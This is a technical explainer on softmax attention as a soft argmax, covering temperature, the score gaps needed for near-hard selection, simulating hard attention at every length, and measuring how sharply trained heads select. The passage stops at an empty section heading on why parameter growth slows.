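# Softmax attention as a soft argmax, and the limits of its sharpness

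## What softmax attention computes, and how it differs from picking the largest score

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, uses softmax attention to move information from one part of its input to another. At each position, it takes a weighted average over the items in the input, with weights set by a function called softmax. Softmax gives every item some weight, but depending on the numbers that enter it, one weight can be close to 1 and the rest close to 0. The average then nearly equals a single item. Researchers usually describe this as a choice, which is approximately correct. They say, for example, that one part of the network picks out the subject of a sentence, or that another finds the largest number in a list.

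### From tokens to a weighted average

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which process the same vectors in parallel, each with its own learned parameters. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and its base model has eight heads in each attention layer.

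An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. Attention is usually compared to a lookup in a store of labelled contents, where the current token's query is the search request, the keys are the labels, and the values are the contents.

Take one position with query $q$, attending to $n$ items with keys $k_1, \dots, k_n$ and values $v_1, \dots, v_n$. For each item the head computes a score,

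$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $q \cdot k_i$ is the dot product (multiply matching entries and add up the results) and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key, 64 in the original base model. Many papers call the score a logit. Softmax turns the $n$ scores into $n$ weights,

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/\theta)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(s_j/\theta)},$$

which all lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The number θ is the temperature; some authors write its inverse, β = 1/θ. Standard attention has θ = 1. The output of the head is the weighted average of the values,

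$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i v_i.$$

The formula has not changed since 2017, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text on deep learning, gives it in the same form. Papers differ on where they put the factor $\sqrt{d_k}$, so anyone comparing score differences across papers has to check. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) defines the logit as the bare dot product. With $d_k$ = 64, its scores are eight times as large as those defined above, and dividing them by a temperature of 8 gives the same weights.

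In a model that generates text from left to right, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. A mask enforces this by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their exponentials zero. The $n$ in the formulas therefore counts only the unmasked items, and is 1 for the first token of a text and 4,000 for the 4,000th.

### Argmax, hard attention and ties

The argmax of a list is the position of its largest entry. For the scores 3, 2, 1, 0, the argmax is the first position, while the max is 3. Written as weights, the argmax is (1, 0, 0, 0). A head that used these weights would output the first value unchanged, which is called hard attention.

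The definition also needs a rule for ties. Suppose the scores are 3, 3, 1, 0. Averaging hard attention splits the weight equally among the highest scores and gives (½, ½, 0, 0). Unique hard attention keeps only one of them, say the leftmost, and gives (1, 0, 0, 0). Below, "hard attention" alone means the averaging kind, but papers differ in how they use the term. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built transformer constructions, traces the unqualified term to one paper that meant the leftmost rule and another that meant averaging. It also lists "saturated attention" as another name for averaging.

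How a head handles ties for the largest score affects what a network can compute. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) points out that two items can have the same key but different values. An averaging head can then summarise all the tied values, while a unique head retrieves only one.

Softmax approaches hard attention as the temperature falls towards zero. To see why, write $s_{\max}$ for the largest score and divide the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $\exp(s_{\max}/\theta)$:

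$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp\left(-(s_{\max} - s_i)/\theta\right)}{\sum_{j} \exp\left(-(s_{\max} - s_j)/\theta\right)}.$$

The winner's term is now exp(0) = 1 at every temperature. Any lower-scoring item has a negative exponent, which goes to minus infinity as θ shrinks to 0, so its term goes to 0. If $r$ items tie for first place, their $r$ terms stay at 1 and each of those items gets weight 1/r in the limit. The limit is the averaging kind of hard attention. (Cotterell and colleagues state their theorem as if the lowest position received all the weight in a tie, but their proof gives two tied items a half each.) As θ grows without bound, every term tends to 1 and every item's weight tends to 1/n.

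In the rewritten formula, scores appear only as differences. Adding 100 to every score changes no weight, and halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling every difference. The most important difference is the gap, Δ, which is the winner's score minus a competitor's. A competitor is any other item, by default the runner-up. The spread, δ, is the largest score minus the smallest.

The name "softmax" hides this relation to argmax. The function returns a soft version of (1, 0, 0, 0), whereas a soft version of the max would return a number near 3. Veličković and colleagues say in a footnote that "softargmax" would be the proper term, but they keep "softmax" because everyone uses it.

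### Four items at three temperatures

Let the four items have scores 3, 2, 1 and 0, so that the gap is 1 and the spread is 3. At θ = 1 the exponentials are 20.09, 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 31.19, so the highest-scoring item's weight is 20.09/31.19, or 0.64. Let the items' values be 10, 20, 30 and 40. Hard attention would return 10.

| Temperature | Weight of item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Output |
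|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 | 15.1 |
| θ = 0.5 | 0.865 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 11.6 |
| θ = 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.000006 | 10.2 |
| θ → 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

At θ = 1, the right item clearly gets the most weight, but the output is still off by half that item's value because the other three items carry 36% of the weight and have larger values. The effect of this leaked weight depends on the values. If all four had been 10, the output would have been 10 at any temperature.

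No finite difference between scores gives the largest one a weight of exactly 1. The exponential of a finite number is positive, so every other finite score adds something to the denominator. Only a score of minus infinity, as in the mask, produces a weight of exactly zero. Computers store numbers with limited precision, however, so a program may round a weight slightly below 1 and print it as 1.0. Yang and colleagues note that once exp(−Δ/θ) rounds to zero, softmax and averaging hard attention coincide exactly.

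Lowering the temperature θ brings softmax close to argmax only when the gap between the largest score and the others is large compared with θ. The gap needed also depends on the number of competing items. With two items scored 3 and 2.999, hard attention gives all the weight to the first, while softmax at θ = 0.25 gives them 0.501 and 0.499. At any temperature above zero, scores that are close enough together produce such a split.

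### Why models train with the soft version

Gradient descent trains a network by computing how a small change to each parameter would alter the error, then moving the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. With hard attention, a small change to a score usually leaves the weights, and therefore the error, unchanged. Raising the runner-up's score from 2 to 2.5 leaves the weights at (1, 0, 0, 0), while raising it past 3 makes them jump to (0, 1, 0, 0). The derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist, so gradient descent has no basis for raising or lowering the runner-up's score.

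Softmax has a derivative at every point. The winner's weight responds to its own score at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_i}{\partial s_i} = \frac{\alpha_i (1 - \alpha_i)}{\theta},$$

and to a competitor's score at the rate $-\alpha_i \alpha_j/\theta$. In the four-item example at θ = 1, the first rate is 0.23: raising the winner's score by 0.1 adds about 0.023 to its weight. The signal fades as the weights approach 0 and 1. At θ = 0.25 the rate is 0.07, and at θ = 0.1 it is 0.0005. This last condition is saturation, in which changing the scores hardly changes the weights and training through the softmax nearly stops.

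Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is meant to prevent saturation. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With 64 entries, the difference between two such dot products has a standard deviation of about 11, and a difference of that size makes one weight about 80,000 times the other. Dividing the scores by 8 reduces the typical ratio to about 4. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that saturation explained why unscaled dot-product attention had done worse than a rival scoring method when $d_k$ was large, but they did not measure the gradients. The assumption of independent entries suits a network near the start of training, and *From Approximation to Emergence* limits the argument to that phase. A trained head can still become very sharp by learning larger query and key matrices.

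One could instead train at zero temperature, which would guarantee a hard choice but give poor gradients. According to Veličković and colleagues, who cite earlier experiments, this tends not to work well for large transformers.

### Two measures of sharpness

Attention is sharp when most of the weight sits on one item, or on a fixed small number of items however long the input is. The simplest measure is the largest weight: 0.64, 0.86 and 0.98 in the example at θ = 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The other common measure is the entropy,

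$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \log \alpha_i,$$

with natural logarithms and with a weight of zero contributing nothing. It is 0 when one item has everything and log n when all n items are equal. For four items the ceiling is log 4 = 1.39, and the example gives 0.95, 0.46 and 0.09. Veličković and colleagues use entropy as their stand-in for sharpness when they plot the heads of a real model.

The two measures can rank the same pair of heads differently. A head that splits its weight evenly between two of four items has a largest weight of 0.50 and an entropy of 0.69. It is less sharp than the four-item example at θ = 1 by largest weight, but sharper by entropy. The largest weight measures how close a head is to choosing a single item, while entropy also reflects how the remaining weight is spread. The even split confines its weight to two items, whereas the example spreads some weight over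 all four.

Cotterell and colleagues prove that, of all possible sets of weights, softmax gives the one that maximises the average score plus θ times the entropy, where θ is the temperature. In the example at θ = 1, the average score is 2.49 and the entropy is 0.95, for a total of 3.44. Putting all the weight on the highest score would raise the average score to 3 but reduce the entropy to 0, for a total of 3. Entropy counts for less as the temperature falls. At θ = 0.25 the softmax total is only 0.005 higher than the total for the hard choice, and at θ = 0 entropy no longer counts, so putting all the weight on the highest score maximises the total.

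### Where the alternatives meet

The score $s_i$ depends only on the query and the key of item $i$. The other items affect the weight of item $i$ only through the softmax denominator, which is the sum of the exponentials of all the scores and is the same for every item.

If the second item's score in the example rises from 2 to 4, with θ = 1, the first item's weight drops from 0.64 to 0.26. Its score is still 3, but the sum in the denominator has grown. If the four original scores stay the same and a fifth item with score 2 is added, the first item's weight drops from 0.64 to 0.52. This is how attention loses sharpness on long inputs. Adding the fifth item doesn't change the ratio between the first two weights, because the ratio for any two items is $\exp((s_i - s_j)/\theta)$, whatever else the input contains.

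A high score does not by itself show that an item beat the others at anything. Suppose a model has to find the largest number in a list, and one head puts a weight of 0.98 on the right token. The head's scores might grow with the size of the number, in which case raising another number above the winner would move the weight. They might instead depend on something unrelated to size, such as the token's place in the list, if the largest number happened to be there. In a network with many layers, keys come from vectors to which earlier layers have already added information about other tokens, so an earlier part of the network may have compared the numbers and marked the largest, and this head may only be finding the mark. The head's weights on that one list are compatible with all three explanations.

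## Calculating the score gap that a near-hard choice needs

Softmax always leaves some weight on the lower-scoring items. The amount depends on the score gap, the temperature and the number of competitors, and can be calculated from the softmax formula alone.

### Competitors with equal scores

Suppose that one item has the largest score and the other $n-1$ items all lie Δ below it. In the softmax formula rewritten so that the winner's term is 1, each competitor adds $e^{-\Delta/\theta}$ to the denominator, so the winner's weight is

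$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-\Delta/\theta}}.$$

To find the gap for a chosen weight, rearrange this to $(n-1)e^{-\Delta/\theta} = (1-p)/p$ and take logarithms:

$$\Delta = \theta \ln\frac{(n-1)\,p}{1-p}.$$

At θ = 1 the required gaps are:

| Items | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 13.8 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 16.1 | 18.4 |
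| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 18.4 | 20.7 |

Multiplying the number of competitors by ten raises the required gap by only 2.3, and cutting the leaked weight to a tenth raises it by about the same amount. But if a head's gap stays fixed as the input gets longer, the winner's weight falls sharply. A gap of 9.1 gives the winner 0.90 of the weight among 1,000 items and 0.08 among 100,000.

For scores given as bare dot products of 64-entry vectors, multiply these gaps by eight: the gap for 0.9 among 1,000 items becomes 73.

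### Competitors with unequal scores

In a real row of attention the competitors' scores differ. Write $\Delta_j$ for the winner's lead over item $j$. The winner's weight is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1+R}, \qquad R = \sum_{j \neq \text{winner}} e^{-\Delta_j/\theta}.$$

R is the competitors' combined weight divided by the winner's weight. For the winner's weight to be at least 0.9, R must be at most 1/9, regardless of how the remaining weight is split among the competitors.

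With θ = 1, three competitors that score 1 below the winner contribute 0.37 each, for a total of 1.10. An item that scores 8 below contributes 0.00034, so about 3,290 such items also total 1.10. With both groups present, the winner's weight is 0.31, and removing either group raises it to 0.48.

The gap to the runner-up therefore gives only a range for the winner's weight. With 1,000 items and a runner-up 5 below the winner, the weight is 0.13 if all the remaining items are level with the runner-up, and 0.993 if they score low enough to be negligible. Putting the runner-up's gap into the equal-score formula gives the minimum weight, but calculating the actual weight requires the whole row of scores.

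Some patterns of scores keep R small at any length. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, analyse one in which the score falls by at least Δ with every step away from the winner, on both sides. (Yang and Chiang are also among the authors of *The Transformer Cookbook*, which is a different work.) At θ = 1, R is then at most

$$2\left(e^{-\Delta} + e^{-2\Delta} + \dots\right) = \frac{2e^{-\Delta}}{1-e^{-\Delta}}.$$

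With Δ = 3 this is 0.105, so the winner gets at least 0.90 of the weight whether there are ten items or a million. But the range of scores has to grow with the number of items, and an item a thousand places away must score at least 3,000 below the winner.

### Lowering the temperature and scaling up the scores

Halving θ has the same effect as doubling every score. Since each score is a dot product, doubling the query vector also doubles the scores. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang et al.) uses this in its hand-built models, multiplying the query matrix by 1/θ and leaving the softmax unchanged.

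You can't tell much about how sharp a model's heads are from its temperature of 1 alone, because training can widen the score gaps by enlarging the query and key matrices. Sharpness depends on Δ/θ, the gap divided by the temperature. A head with a gap of 1 among 1,000 items needs either a temperature of 0.11 to reach a weight of 0.9, or scores 9.1 times as large at temperature 1.

Rescaling preserves the order of the scores, so if the wrong item has the largest score, a lower temperature gives it more weight. Exact ties stay tied at every temperature. A constant factor also suits only a limited range of lengths, so log-length scaling increases the factor with the number of items.

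### From leaked weight to output error

The damage from leaked weight depends on how far the other values lie from the winner's value, $v_w$. The weights sum to 1, so

$$y - v_w = \sum_{j \neq w} \alpha_j (v_j - v_w), \qquad \|y - v_w\| \le (1-p)\,D,$$

where D is the largest distance between the winner's value and any other value. In the earlier example with values 10, 20, 30 and 40, D is 30. At θ = 1 the bound is 10.7 and the actual error 5.1; at θ = 0.25 they are 0.55 and 0.19. The bound is exact when all the leaked weight falls on values at distance D, as it does if the winner's value is 1 and every other value is 0.

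A later layer can remove such an error completely if the correct values come from a small, known set. Each transformer layer follows its attention heads with a feedforward network, a small network that processes every position separately. It can contain the function

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(x - \tfrac14\right) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(x - \tfrac34\right),$$

where ReLU(x) is x for positive x and 0 otherwise. This function returns exactly 0 for anything up to 1/4 and exactly 1 for anything from 3/4 up. If all values are 0 or 1, a winner's weight of 0.75 is enough, and the next layer receives an input with no error at all. Errors then can't build up over many layers.

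For 1,000 items with equal competitors, a weight of 0.75 requires a gap of 8.0 at θ = 1. The *Cookbook* uses a slightly more cautious rule, θ = Δ/ln(8N) for inputs of up to N items, which gives a gap of 9.0. This gap is larger because Yang and colleagues start from a bound on the total change in all the weights, which counts the leaked weight twice, once as the winner's loss and once as the competitors' gain.

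Larger values require a larger gap. Suppose the value of each item is its position number, from 1 to 1,000, and the output has to be within 1/4 of the right number. D can now be 999, and with equal competitors the required gap rises to 15.2. If instead the score falls with the square of the distance from the winner, by Δ one place away and 4Δ two places away, the items with very wrong values get almost no weight. Yang, Chiang and colleagues prove that the error is then at most $\tfrac32 e^{-\Delta}$ for Δ of at least 1, so a gap of 1.8 is enough at any length.

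Rounding requires a larger network when there are many possible values. A feedforward network with ReLU units computes a piecewise linear function, and rounding to $b$ bits takes at least $2^b$ pieces. A network with $\ell$ layers of width $m$ has at most $(2m)^\ell$ pieces. Two layers therefore need to be at least 16 units wide to round to 10 bits, and at least 512 units wide to round to 20 bits. If the values can be any real numbers, there is no nearest permitted value to round to, and the error passes to the next layer.

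When a language model outputs the highest-scoring token, small errors in the final scores need not change the output. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) relies on this for a hand-built model. Under averaging hard attention, the correct symbol's final score is at least 1 higher than every other symbol's, so the answer stays the same when softmax replaces hard attention, for inputs up to a fixed maximum length.

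### When the computer's arithmetic makes attention exactly hard

In *The Transformer Cookbook*, Yang and colleagues scale up the queries until $e^{-\Delta/\theta}$ for the closest competitor rounds to zero in the computer's limited precision. Every other competitor's term is at least as small, so it also rounds to zero. Only the tied winners are left, each with a term of exactly 1.

Once each competitor's term $e^{-\Delta/\theta}$ rounds to zero, the number of competitors no longer matters. In the standard 32-bit floating-point format, where the smallest positive number is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, this happens when the gap exceeds roughly 104 temperatures, compared with the 16 that give a weight of 0.9 among a million items. In the standard 16-bit format, where the smallest positive number is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, a gap of a little over 17 temperatures is enough.

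The winner's weight rounds to 1 at a much smaller gap than the competitors' weights need to round to 0. In 32-bit arithmetic with a single competitor, a gap of 17 is enough, even though the competitor still has a weight of about $4 \times 10^{-8}$. Confirming that attention is exactly hard therefore requires checking that the competitors' weights are zero.

### Simulating hard attention at every length

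Researchers often assume hard attention when proving that a transformer can carry out an algorithm, because it makes the construction exact. Yang, Chiang and colleagues ask when such a proof can be extended to softmax attention. They want one set of parameters that works at every input length, and a method that covers whole classes of hard-attention transformers.

A theorem that Michael Hahn published in 2020 limits how closely softmax attention can approximate a hard choice on long inputs. It assumes that the attention is ordinary softmax, that the number and values of the parameters do not depend on the input length n, that every operation on a single position is Lipschitz-continuous (its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input), and that the position embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position, stay below a fixed size. Under these assumptions,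 changing one input token changes any output by at most a constant times 1/n, whereas with hard attention one token can change the output by a fixed amount at any length.

The shrinking difference matters most when one part of a network feeds another. Chiang and Cholak built a softmax transformer that computes whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, but the difference between its "yes" and "no" outputs approaches zero as the string gets longer. A later component that requires a clear 0 or 1 can't use that output.

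There are four known ways round the theorem, and each gives up one assumption:

- Temperature scaling gives up ordinary softmax. The temperature falls as n grows.
- Rounding the activations to a number of bits proportional to log n gives up fixed parameters, because the network that does the rounding has to grow with n.
- Layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, can blow up a tiny difference to a fixed one. This gives up Lipschitz continuity, and it works only without the small constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.
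- Position embeddings that grow with n give up the fixed limit on their size. They can supply the large scores directly.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues work with temperature scaling and growing position embeddings, and leave layer normalisation out of their model altogether. Their main results are these:

| What softmax simulates | With a falling temperature | With temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unique hard attention with masking | θ = 1/n, bounded position embeddings | position embeddings growing as n |
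| A temporal logic with counting | θ = 1/n, position embeddings growing as n² | position embeddings growing as n³ |
| Any averaging hard-attention transformer | 1/θ of order (1/Δ) log(nx/Δ) | no general result |

Here Δ is the smallest gap between the top score and any lower score, over all inputs of length n, all layers and all positions, and x is the largest entry in the input vectors, or 1 if every entry is smaller than 1.

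Unique hard attention needs a rule for breaking ties, and the factor of n comes from that rule. Suppose a head has to find the rightmost token that meets some condition. A token scores 1 if it meets the condition and 0 if not, plus a bonus of j/(2n) for being at position j. The bonus is at most 1/2, so tokens that fail the condition still score below those that meet it, but tied tokens at adjacent positions end up only 1/(2n) apart. Multiplying all the scores by 6n turns that difference into 3. The scores then fall by at least 3 with each step down the ranking, so the output error is at most $4e^{-3}$ = 0.20 for values between 0 and 1, and a feedforward network rounds it away. Given Hahn's theorem, we shouldn't expect any construction of this kind to work with a factor that grows more slowly than n.

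When a model generates text, the final length of its input is not known in advance. For such models, the proof therefore uses a temperature of 1/i² at position i, and it covers only the backward-looking part of the logic.

The counting logic can express the odd-number-of-1s task. Attention that weights all i tokens so far equally returns the share of 1s, which is the count divided by i. A second attention step looks up the position whose number equals the count, using scores that fall with the square of the distance. Dividing by i shrinks the score gaps by a factor of i, and a temperature of 1/n compensates. The result is close enough to the true count for a feedforward network to make exact comparisons. The position embeddings must contain i and i², so this simulation drops two of Hahn's assumptions.

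Averaging hard attention in general offers no such rounding, because the values inside the network can be any real numbers. The proof has to follow the error from layer to layer instead. If the scores entering a softmax are each off by at most ε, the weights differ from the hard ones by a total of at most

$$2n\,e^{-\Delta/\theta} + \frac{4\varepsilon}{\theta}.$$

The first term is leakage and shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls. The second grows, because a sharper softmax magnifies errors in the scores. For 1,000 items, a gap of 1 and score errors of 0.001, the two terms are 0.091 and 0.040 at a temperature of θ = 0.1. At θ = 0.05, the leakage is negligible and the second term is 0.080. Lowering the temperature further makes the bound worse unless the score errors also shrink.

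In the full proof they do shrink, because a lower temperature also reduces the leakage in all the earlier layers. The theorem guarantees an output error below any chosen inverse power of n when softmax at the stated temperature replaces hard attention and the model's parameters stay the same. The constant hidden in "of order" grows exponentially with the number of layers.

If the gap stays fixed and the inputs stay bounded, 1/θ has to grow only like log n, which agrees with the formula at the start of this section. But in many published constructions, the gap shrinks as the input gets longer. Yang, Chiang and colleagues list one with a gap of 1/n, one with a gap of order 1/n², and a programming language for transformers, S-RASP, whose compiled programs have gaps of order 1/n³. For a gap of order 1/n³, 1/θ has to grow like n³ log n, which is about 7 billion at 1,000 tokens. I would not infer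 much about trained models from a proof that needs such a factor, even though it settles the mathematical question.

### Dictionary lookup as a worked case

When a head in a hand-built model has to find one of N keys, the gap depends on how the designer encodes the keys. The *Cookbook* gives each key its own coordinate, with a 1 there and 0 elsewhere, which produces a gap of 1 between dot products but requires vectors with N entries. Nearly perpendicular vectors still leave a gap of about 1/2, and the number of entries they need is proportional only to log N. An encoding that includes each position's number and its square has a fixed number of entries and a gap of 1, but the entries grow without limit as N grows. If both the number of entries and their size are limited, the encodings must get closer together as N grows, and the gap shrinks.

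Hampe, Strobl and colleagues (2026), in *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup*, study a case of this last kind. The input is a list of key–value pairs followed by a target key, and the model has to return the matching value. They place the N possible tokens at equal distances around a circle, so that two numbers encode each token. The dot product of two codes is 1 if they match and at most 1 − 1/N² if not. With averaging hard attention, a single head then does the lookup without error. (The target key also matches itself, so it ties with the right pair at a weight of 1/2 each. Its own value is zero, and the model doubles all values to compensate.)

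With 1,000 tokens, the score gap between a match and the nearest wrong key is 0.000010. At θ = 1 the head barely distinguishes any of the keys. The temperature it needs also depends on the values, because they sit on the same kind of circle as the keys and the output step picks the nearest of 1,000 points. A total weight of 0.9 on the two matching positions would not be enough to guarantee the right output, because if the remaining 0.1 fell on a value a quarter of the way round the circle, the output would move by about 35 places.

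The output lands on the right point only if the leaked weight stays below about 0.3% of the weight on the correct pair. Almost all of the leakage comes from the two nearest keys, because the next two have scores about four times as far below the top score. The condition is therefore roughly $2e^{-\Delta/\theta} < 0.003$, which requires a gap Δ of at least about 6.5θ, so θ has to be about 0.0000015.

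Hampe and colleagues widen the gap by adding a second circle on which the tokens go round 88 times as fast, so that neighbours on the first circle land far apart on the second. This doubles the number of entries in the code and raises the gap to 0.0077, nearly 800 times as large. They tested codes with one, two, four and eight circles on random dictionaries of 100 pairs, lowering the temperature step by step without any training. All four reached 100% accuracy, and the codes with more circles did so at temperatures closer to 1.

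The smallest code suffices in theory, but one-layer models that used it stayed near chance after training, even when they started from the hand-built parameters. With two circles, models that started from the hand-built parameters exceeded 99% accuracy, while randomly initialised models needed larger vectors to match them.

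## Measuring how sharply a trained head selects

Unlike a hand-built head, whose designer knows the score gap in advance, a trained head has a gap that nobody set, so measuring how sharply the trained head selects requires recording its scores.

### Recording one row

For a given head and token position, the row is the list of scores between that position's query and each item the position may attend to.

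1. Run the model and save the row's scores as they enter softmax, after the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ and after any rescaling or capping in the model. Drop the masked items, whose scores of minus infinity would make the spread infinite.
2. Compute the largest weight, the entropy, the gap to the runner-up and the spread. Note the number of items and which item won.
3. Repeat at other positions, on other inputs and at other lengths, and report the range as well as the average.

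Some software returns only the weights, but $s_i - s_j = \theta \ln(\alpha_i/\alpha_j)$ still gives the score differences, provided neither weight has rounded to zero. In the standard 16-bit format, a weight rounds to zero when its score is more than about $17\theta$ below the highest score.

Storing every weight is impractical on long inputs: one head has over 8 billion of them at 131,072 tokens. Veličković and colleagues compute the entropy in a single pass over the row, keeping the largest score so far, $m$, and two running sums, $\Lambda = \sum_j e^{s_j - m}$ and $K = \sum_j s_j e^{s_j - m}$. Whenever a new largest score turns up, both sums are multiplied by $e^{m_{\text{old}} - m_{\text{new}}}$. At θ = 1 the entropy is then

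$$H = m + \ln \Lambda - \frac{K}{\Lambda},$$

and the largest weight is 1/Λ. (Their appendix gives the formula with the opposite sign, so anyone who copies it will get negative entropies.)

Comparisons across lengths should use the same texts at every length. *SHARPDRAFT* (Park, Jo and colleagues, 2026) measured attention in a small draft model, which proposes tokens for a larger model to check. It had 30 texts at about 2,000 items but only 4 at about 32,000, because most ended earlier. Averaging whatever texts remain at each length would mix the effect of length with the effect of changing the texts.

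### What each number leaves out

Here are three rows of 1,000 items at θ = 1:

| Scores | Largest weight | Entropy | Gap | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two items at 30, the rest at 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 30 |
| One item at 9.57, the rest at 0 | 0.935 | 0.69 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| One item at 1, one at −29, the rest at 0 | 0.003 | 6.91 | 1 | 30 |

The row with two tied items and the row with a single winner have equal entropy, but their largest weights are 0.50 and 0.935. The tied row's entropy comes entirely from the split between two items, while most of the single-winner row's comes from the remaining 0.065 of weight spread over 999 items. Maximum entropy also grows with the number of items, so an entropy of 2 nats is 72% of the maximum for 16 items and 24% for 4,000.

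The largest weight barely reflects differences in the score gap once it is close to 1. Weights of 0.999 and 0.9999 look almost the same, but with 999 equal competitors they correspond to gaps of 13.8 and 16.1, and the larger gap would still give a weight of 0.999 with ten times as many competitors. The gap between the top two scores doesn't account for the number of competitors or the scores of those below the runner-up. The spread depends only on the highest and lowest scores, so a single very low score can make it large even when the weights are almost uniform.

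Park and colleagues separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the number of items. For a single winner with weight $p$ at θ = 1, their identity reads

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = F - \ln(n-1), \qquad F = s_{\max} - \ln\left(\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq \text{winner}} e^{s_j}\right).$$

F is the gap between the winner's score and its competitors' scores that would give the winner the same weight if all the competitors had equal scores. It is 9.6 for the single-winner row and 1.0 for the row with the very low score. For the tied row it is 6.9, which is misleading because one item provides all the competition. The general version compares the top $k$ items with the rest, and with $k$ = 2 it gives 30 for the tied row. I would report F next to the four basic numbers whenever lengths differ.

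None of these numbers measures whether the head gave the most weight to the right item, or whether that item's content mattered. For example, attention sinks are tokens that draw large weights without being selected for their content, and a head that attends to one scores as sharp on every measure.

### How large the spread can get

A head's parameters and inputs set an upper limit on its spread. Let $y$ be the vector from which the head computes the query, $x_i$ the vectors from which it computes the keys, and Q and K the query and key matrices. The largest singular value of a matrix, σ, is the greatest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. A bare dot product therefore can't exceed $\sigma_Q\,\sigma_K\,\|y\|\,\|x_i\|$ in size, whether positive or negative. In Proposition 3.1 of Veličković and colleagues, this gives

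$$\delta \le 2\,\sigma_Q\,\sigma_K\,\|y\|\,\max_i \|x_i\|.$$

For scores as defined in this report, divide the right-hand side by $\sqrt{d_k}$.

The spread is at least as large as the gap, so reaching the gap of 73 calculated earlier (for a weight of 0.9 among 1,000 items, in bare dot products with $d_k$ = 64) requires the product of the two singular values and the two norms to be at least 36. Many models normalise the vectors just before computing queries and keys, which fixes $\|y\|$ and $\|x_i\|$, so any further growth in this product must come from the matrices.

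A low bound rules out a sharp head, but a head with a high bound may still not be sharp, because the spread reaches the bound only if one key points in exactly the query's direction, another points in the opposite direction, and both have the maximum length.

Veličković and colleagues tracked the bound while training a model with a single attention head. The model received sets of 5 to 16 items, each with a priority and a class, and had to output the class of the item with the highest priority. Over ten training runs, the spread stayed below the bound. The spread and the norms of the relevant vectors and matrices grew together, even though the training objective penalized large parameters.

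### How training widens the gaps

When the right item already has the largest score, a wider gap between it and the other scores moves more weight onto it and usually lowers the error a little. The weight never reaches 1, so there is always room for further improvement.

Early evidence for this growth in language models comes from *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, in which Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) examined 104 checkpoints from the training of T5-base, a 220-million-parameter model. The norm of its parameters grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps, while their direction stabilized. They also prove that if all parameters grow without limit at the same rate, the network approaches a "saturated" network, in which averaging hard attention replaces softmax.

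To test how close real models were to that limit, they multiplied all the parameters by 1,000 and compared the resulting internal vectors with the originals. In the final layer, the cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet and 0.65 for RoBERTa. The four small models they trained themselves all reached 1.00.

A head can be saturated in this sense without being sharp. In the two small models trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection, many heads attended to about one position, but another large group attended to about 41, roughly the average number of positions available. A head that scores every position equally keeps its uniform weights however much its parameters grow, so the parameter norm can't replace the scores as a measure of sharpness.

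Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, worked out which direction the growth takes in a simple model. They fix the values and train only a query vector $p$. Each token has a usefulness for the correct label, which they call its "score", though it comes from the value and not from the query and key. The relevant direction solves

$$\min \|p\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad p \cdot (k_{\text{winner}} - k_t) \ge 1$$

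for every other token $t$ in every training input. For a query of a given length, this direction makes the smallest gap in the training data as large as possible. As the query grows longer in that direction, every gap grows in proportion and attention approaches a hard choice.

Their global theorem for gradient descent applies only when each input has a single most useful token and all its other tokens are equally useful. The query's norm then grows without limit, but their proof that its direction converges to the solution above covers only the case of a single training input. In general, gradient descent may settle on a token that is more useful than its closest rivals in the constraint above but not the most useful overall, and growing gaps can then fix attention on that token. According to *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025), most later work also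 concerned the attention weights of a single layer.

Two papers reach similar conclusions in other small models. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) studies a task in which the model must find a matching earlier item and copy from it. Under technical assumptions, the norm of the combined query-key matrix grows with the logarithm of training time, and in the limit attention falls entirely on the true match. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) finds that training scores and values together pushes attention towards low entropy even when many higher-entropy solutions would give the same predictions, so a sharp head doesn't prove that the task required sharp attention.

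### Why the growth slows

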